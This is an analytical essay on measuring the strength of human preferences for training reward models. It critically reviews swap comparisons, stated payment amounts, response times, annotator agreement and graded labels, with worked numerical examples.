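In 1955, Suppes and Winet described a way to compare two improvements without involving chance. A housewife owns a toaster and a waxer. She can exchange the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender, but not both. If she takes the waffle iron, she prefers a waffle iron to a toaster at least as much as she prefers a blender to a waxer. In general, wx ≽ yz holds if someone who has both x and z would at least as soon exchange x for w as exchange z for y.

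Suppes and Winet also suggested asking how much she would pay for each swap, or how long she would work for it. Unlike a choice between swaps, these versions make money or work part of each option. Baccelli and Mongin point out that one must then assume that she ranks amounts of money or work the same way whatever appliances she owns, and that some amount exactly makes up for the difference between any two appliances.

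For the swaps to yield a utility function whose differences represent them, the comparisons must be complete and transitive, and they must add up along a chain. They must also obey a reversal axiom:

wx ≽ yz if and only if zy ≽ xw.

If going from the toaster to the waffle iron is the bigger improvement, then going back must be the bigger loss. Baccelli and Mongin call this the crucial axiom and refer to a 2006 catalogue of such systems by Köbberling. Suppes and Winet had used a much stronger axiom, under which a move from x to y counts as much as a move from y to x. This is true of distances between towns, but it would make the housewife indifferent between gaining a waffle iron and losing it.

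Baccelli and Mongin conclude that, of Suppes's three sources of evidence, only swaps both consist of real choices and are about preference differences. They claim that every axiom for swaps can be read as a statement about such differences, unlike the axioms for lotteries and choice frequencies, but they don't go through the axioms one by one.

One objection is that the experimenter sometimes has to force the choice. The housewife will gladly choose between two exchanges that are both improvements, but to compare two losses, the experimenter must tell her to give up something she would rather keep. Baccelli and Mongin reply that all experiments rely on instructions, and that swapping appliances is no stranger than choosing between lotteries with numerical probabilities. The experimenter can also avoid the problem by asking only about improvements and using the reversal axiom to infer the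 comparisons of losses.

Another objection is that economists expect experimenters to reward choices, so the housewife should actually receive the waffle iron. Baccelli and Mongin accept that this complicates matters, but doubt that the problem is worse here than in the lottery experiments by Allais and by Kahneman and Tversky. Nobody seems to have tried the method before 1965, when Luce and Suppes wrote that they knew of no experiment that had used it.

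A more serious difficulty, in my view, is that the housewife will end up with either a waffle iron and a waxer or a toaster and a blender. Her choice ranks these two pairs, and it compares the two improvements only if the value of a pair is the sum of the values of its parts:

u(w) + u(z) ≥ u(x) + u(y).

An even-chance gamble gave the same inequality, but it offered a chance of either item instead of both. Suppose she needs a blender to make batter. She may take the blender because a waffle iron is not much use without one. Once she has the blender, she may want to replace the toaster far more than she ever wanted to replace the waxer. So swaps between goods avoid the assumption about money but still require one about how the goods interact.

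The assumption is much safer for a chatbot. Suppose it gives poor answers to two users, one asking about a drug dose and the other about a wedding toast, and a developer asks annotators which answer to improve. The person who needs the dose gains nothing from a better toast. The annotators also compare improvements on different prompts, which they can't do with the labels in Whitfill and Slocum's impossibility theorem.

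Swaps can also show when the method has failed. Suppose an annotator would rather improve the dose than the toast from poor to fair, and again from fair to good. She should then also prefer to improve the dose when either could go from poor to good. If she chooses the toast instead, no utility scale fits her answers. The drawback is that swaps require many questions, because each answer gives only one inequality. Sorting 100 improvements by size can take at least 525 answers, and finding the ratios between them also requires a chain of equal steps.

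The economist Georgios Gerasimou has studied comparisons of intensity that meet weaker conditions. For example, one could require only that a step be larger than any step inside it, without requiring steps to add up. Savage's boy could meet that condition if his preference between the two bicycles were strong and his preferences between each bicycle and the pony were slight. A developer could use such strengths as preference margins between pairs of responses, but couldn't turn them into a score for each response.

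### Asking what an improvement is worth

Asking people how much they would pay for an improvement measures its size with a single question. Whitfill and Slocum hired five annotators, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, who gave more than 25,000 judgments on pairs of responses from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. For each pair, the annotators picked the better response and entered the most they would happily pay to get it instead of the other. They earned about $15 an hour, with bonuses for agreeing with one another. The annotators reported informally that naming an amount made each pair take 6 to 10 per cent longer.

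Nobody actually paid, so the objection about unrewarded choices applies here too. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in experimental economics that found real and hypothetical payments do not differ greatly.

The training changes very little. If an annotator would pay w to get response y′ instead of y, the loss is

(r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w)².

The best gap for a single label is therefore w, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss would make it infinite.

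Some of the amounts are plausible as measures of preference strength. In one pair, one response fully answered a question about data structures and the other was just the error message "#NAME?". The annotator's amount was 6.34. In another pair, both responses adequately explained the term "nuclear family", and the amount was 0.13. A label recording only which response was preferred would have missed this difference. However, on a separate set of pairs that several annotators labelled, they agreed only about 67 per cent of the time.

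Whitfill and Slocum propose dividing each annotator's amounts by that annotator's standard deviation, since a rich person may offer more for everything. They justify this on the grounds that all rewards can be multiplied by the same constant. But dividing by each annotator's own standard deviation multiplies different prompts by different constants, which their uniqueness theorem does not allow. If one annotator mostly saw medical questions and another mostly wedding toasts, the division would make the average improvement in a toast count as much as the average improvement in medical advice. Giving annotators similar mixtures of prompts would avoid this. Having them price some of the same improvements would also help, but the annotators' training data did not overlap.

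To check whether the amounts contain information, Whitfill and Slocum trained one model on the labels and another on the amounts, and used both to predict amounts in held-out data. The model trained on the amounts had a mean squared error 55.92 per cent lower than the other's. They argue that the errors would have been similar if the amounts had added only noise.

That doesn't follow, because squared error also penalises gaps for being on the wrong scale. Suppose the stated amounts varied randomly around an average, and the second model learned to predict that average for every pair. If the first model's gaps had the same average but varied independently of the amounts, with 1.27 times their variance, its error would be 2.27 times the second model's. The second model's error would be 56 per cent lower, even though neither model's predictions were related to differences in strength between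 pairs. A correlation between predicted and stated amounts would be better evidence.

In another experiment, Whitfill and Slocum tested the amounts against a separate judgment by the annotators. They took pairs of models that differed on only three prompts. Annotators compared and priced the responses to each prompt, then said which model they preferred overall. Whitfill and Slocum used either the comparison labels or the amounts to decide which model should get more weight. Across 401 cases, this decision matched the annotators' preference 90.27 per cent of the time with the amounts and 83.29 per cent with the labels.

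The two methods disagreed in 48 cases. In 12 of these the annotator was indifferent, so either choice counted as right. In the other 36, the amounts were right 32 times and the labels 4 times. This is the best evidence in the paper that stated amounts can settle trade-offs between prompts. But the researchers had piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded the one whose first results looked promising, which probably makes the advantage look larger than it is. An annotator who remembered her three prices could also have chosen a model by adding them up.

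The benefit was less clear when they trained a chatbot on the real data. The table compares DPO on labels with the version that uses amounts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, classified each improvement as substance or style.

| Measure | Labels | Amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks held-out pairs as the annotator did | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by the stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
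| The same, improvements in substance only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, improvements in style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a test of chatbots | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Training on amounts did better on expensive improvements and worse on style, as one would hope if it gave more weight to what annotators valued. But in the first row, both models did hardly better than chance. Whitfill and Slocum describe the last row as almost 55 per cent more wins, a gain of 2.1 percentage points, and give no margin of error. The results also depended heavily on the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a penalty a tenth as strong, the figures in the first row became 50 and 65 per cent, and when the penalty was 2.5 times as strong, both fell to 34 per cent.

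### Payment and attitude to risk

Whitfill and Slocum prove that, with enough data, training on these amounts always selects the model the developer likes best. The proof assumes that her utility is quasi-linear, meaning that it equals the reward plus a fixed multiple of money. Training averages the reward over responses, so the reward is a vNM utility, and the assumption therefore implies that the developer is risk-neutral in money.

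Suppose Anna and Ben again value a catastrophe at 0, a mediocre result at 0.8 and a good result at 1, and for both of them a value of 1 is worth $10,000. Each would pay $8,000 to get a mediocre result instead of a catastrophe, and $2,000 more to get a good one. Training on these amounts gives the three results rewards of 0, 8,000 and 10,000 for both people. An action that gives the good result 90 per cent of the time and a catastrophe otherwise has an expected reward of 9,000, so training favours it over a guaranteed mediocre result. Anna agrees with that ranking, but Ben prefers the guaranteed mediocre result.

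Ben's answers were honest. If he pays m for result y′, and we measure money in the same units as value, his utility is f(v(y′) − m). He is indifferent between paying and keeping result y when

f(v(y′) − m) = f(v(y)), so m = v(y′) − v(y).

Both the payment and the improvement are certain, so Ben's caution, which f expresses, can't affect the amount. Averaging the amounts ranks lotteries as Ben does only if f is a straight line. Treating the payments as the reward to be averaged therefore means assuming Bouyssou and Vansnick's bridging condition again, this time for money.

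The assumption may do little harm when the stakes are a few dollars. Most of the Stanford students had curved utility even for gains and losses of less than a dollar, but the resulting errors are small at such low stakes. The assumption matters most for expensive improvements, where payment questions are also supposed to be most useful. A developer could check the assumption by asking annotators some lottery questions about improvements they have already priced.

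### Ranking comparisons by response time

Response times take almost no effort to record, and people tend to choose faster when their preference is stronger. But some annotators are faster than others, and long responses take longer to read. Kaufmann and colleagues' method, ResponseRank, therefore compares times only within groups where such influences are similar, such as one annotator's answers. It uses only the order of the times.

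Suppose an annotator makes three comparisons, in 1.2, 1.7 and 2.3 seconds. ResponseRank ranks the comparisons from quickest to slowest and puts an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero at the end. Let g₁, g₂ and g₃ be the reward gaps that the network predicts in favour of the chosen responses. The Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to rankings, gives this ranking the probability

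e^(g₁)/(e^(g₁) + e^(g₂) + e^(g₃) + 1) × e^(g₂)/(e^(g₂) + e^(g₃) + 1) × e^(g₃)/(e^(g₃) + 1).

The first factor is the probability that the quickest comparison comes first among all four, the second is the probability that the next quickest comes first among the remaining three, and so on. With gaps of 1.7, 1.0 and 0.5, the ranking's probability is 0.16. If the gaps for the quickest and slowest comparisons are swapped, it falls to 0.04. Training therefore favours wider gaps for quicker answers, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss is the same in both cases. The imaginary comparison pushes the gaps above zero, so that chosen responses score higher than rejected ones. If a group contains only one real comparison, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, so a developer can mix timed and untimed data.

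Response times show at most which gap should be larger. How many times larger it is comes from the formula, as with choice frequencies and few options. A quick answer may also just reflect an easy choice.

### Measuring whether a model has learned strength

Kaufmann and colleagues also proposed the Pearson Distance Correlation to test whether scores capture preference strength. It is the ordinary correlation, across all pairs of items, between the size of the true utility difference and the size of the predicted difference, ignoring signs.

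Suppose four items have true utilities of 0, 1, 3 and 7, so the six true differences between them are 1, 3, 7, 2, 6 and 4. The table shows the measure for several sets of predicted scores.

| Predicted scores | Pairs in the right order | Pearson Distance Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 7, 11, 19 (doubled, plus 5) | 6 of 6 | 1.00 |
| 0, −1, −3, −7 (reversed) | 0 of 6 | 1.00 |
| 0, 1, 9, 49 (squared) | 6 of 6 | 0.94 |
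| 0, 1, 2, 3 (equal steps) | 6 of 6 | 0.81 |
| 0, 4, 6, 7 (largest step first) | 6 of 6 | 0.33 |

The first row shows that the unit and zero point don't affect the score, although they would affect squared error. The second shows that a model can get every preference backwards and still have a perfect score. Kaufmann and colleagues wanted the measure not to depend on whether the order is right, so they recommend reporting accuracy as well.

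The other rows suggest that moderate values are hard to interpret. Kaufmann and colleagues take a value clearly above zero as evidence that a model has learned something about the size of utility differences. The model with equal steps has done so in a sense, but it has learned only the ranking. Baccelli showed that a ranking already determines which of two differences is larger when one contains the other. The model in the last row puts the three neighbouring steps in exactly the wrong order of size and still scores 0.33. A better baseline than zero would be the value that the ranking alone can achieve.

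In practice, one can calculate this measure exactly only for artificial data, because nobody knows the true utilities of real responses.

### What response times and agreement achieved

In their artificial experiments, Kaufmann and colleagues drew utilities from a random function and simulated response times that tended to fall as the utility difference grew. They ran three versions with different assumptions about errors and trained on 50 comparisons at a time. ResponseRank matched the Bradley–Terry model's results with 61 to 83 per cent of the data. With all the data, the Pearson Distance Correlation rose from 0.53 to 0.67 in the version without errors, and from 0.50 to 0.56 in a version that simulated how people accumulate evidence before choosing.

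Shuffled response times led to worse results than ignoring times. A method that assumed a fixed formula linking times to preference strength also did worse than ignoring times, because the simulated annotators worked at different speeds. When all annotators worked at the same speed and the formula was correct, that method was as good as ResponseRank or slightly better. Using only the order of the times loses some precision but protects against a wrong formula.

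Real response times were much less useful. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people compared 10,461 pairs of responses, with four annotations per pair. They tested the models on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models that uses different data.

| Evidence of strength | Score on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| None (Bradley–Terry) | 52.6% |
| Agreement among four annotators | 55.6% |
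| Annotators' own ratings, "slight" or "clear" | 53.2% |
| Response time | 47.2% |
| Random ranking | 47.7% |

Response times did no better than random rankings. Within a typical annotator's answers, they had a correlation of only −0.08 with agreement, but +0.47 with the length of the texts. This may be partly because annotators also had to rate several qualities and justify their choices, so the recorded times covered much more than the choice itself. A simpler task might yield more useful times, but a developer should check them against agreement on a small sample before training on them.

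Agreement was the only signal that clearly helped. To calculate it, Kaufmann and colleagues counted each clear preference as 1 and each slight one as 0.5, made votes against the chosen response negative, and took the average. Three clear votes for a response and one slight vote against it give (3 − 0.5)/4, or 0.625. Training on this signal matched the Bradley–Terry score with about 30 per cent fewer pairs. But each pair needed four annotations instead of one, so the total number of annotations was about 2.8 times as high.

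Agreement also has the same weakness as choice frequencies, since avoiding a spelling mistake and avoiding dangerous advice can both score 1. The improvement on RewardBench 2 shows that agreement helps a reward model order new responses correctly, but not that the sizes of the gaps became more accurate.

In the control experiments, Kaufmann and colleagues tested whether better reward models lead to better behaviour. They trained reward models on simulated preferences, with exact reward differences as the evidence of strength, and software agents used these models to learn to move simulated bodies or merge into traffic. The final results were better with ResponseRank than with Bradley–Terry in three of the four tasks and worse in the fourth, but with five runs per task, many of the differences were within the margin of error. In the swimming task, ResponseRank averaged 168 against Bradley–Terry's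 21, but its results varied too much between runs for the comparison to show much. Even exact information about strength therefore gave no reliable advantage at this scale.

### Graded labels

Asking annotators to say "slightly better" or "much better" is the simplest way to learn about strength. When Meta trained Llama 2 in 2023, it used such grades to set a margin m in the loss, which became

−ln σ(g − m),

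where g is the gap between the chosen and the rejected response. If the gap is 2, the ordinary loss pushes for a wider one with a strength of 0.12. With a margin of 3, the push is 0.73. The network therefore tries harder to separate responses that annotators consider very different. But Meta chose the number for each grade, so any ratio between "much better" and "slightly better" came from Meta and not from the annotators. It dropped the margin for Llama 3 in 2024, after finding that it helped less as the amount of data grew.

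Whitfill and Slocum reject rating scales because a rating of 5 out of 5 doesn't mean five times as good as 1 out of 5. The results on MultiPref also suggest that a coarse scale adds little. Using the grades "slight" and "clear" raised the score on RewardBench 2 by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. ResponseRank could use the grades only when it could pair a slight preference with a clear one from the same annotator, and a third of the comparisons had no such partner.

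Grades can still make labels more precise. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2025) points out that binary labels discard ties and answers such as "slightly better". In MultiPref, 26 per cent of the annotations were ties. Kaufmann and colleagues left them out, although a tie is good evidence of a small gap. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* proves that finer grades improve the theoretical guarantees for a reward model if the labels are right on average across annotators. Roughly, if each grade stands for a probability, the average grade must equal the probability that an annotator prefers the response.

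Suppose a developer treats "slightly better" as a 75 per cent chance that an annotator would choose the response. If every annotator gives that grade, the fitted reward gap is ln 3, or about 1.10, the same as if three quarters of them had chosen the response. Grades used this way help the developer estimate choice frequencies from fewer labels. The gap is still a log odds, so it measures the strength of a preference only if choice frequency does.

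### How the question shapes the answer

All these methods depend on how annotators understand the task. Whitfill and Slocum asked for some answers in money and others as multiples of a reference improvement worth 1, and combined them in one dataset. The two kinds of answer should give the same ratios, and having annotators give both for some pairs would show whether they do.

Stephane Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reported in 2025 that researchers can change people's comparisons by rewording the question or by training people to follow a particular model of preference. The team wanted the comparisons to match the model that a developer assumes when fitting rewards, without changing people's underlying goals.

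Suppose annotators watch two recordings of a delivery robot. In the first, the robot starts next to the door, wanders and eventually delivers the parcel. In the second, it starts far away and takes the shortest route, but the recording ends before it arrives. Annotators who are asked "Which result is better?" will probably choose the first, and those who are asked "Which robot made better decisions?" will probably choose the second. A developer who fits the same reward model separately to each set of answers will get different rewards, even though all the annotators want the same thing from the robot.

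Training annotators can therefore correct a mismatch between what they report and what the developer assumes. But if annotators have learned to answer as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, a good fit shows that the training worked and is no longer independent evidence that the fitted gaps measure how strongly they prefer one response to another. To get such evidence, the developer would have to test the gaps against something the training did not cover, such as choices between swaps or between whole models.
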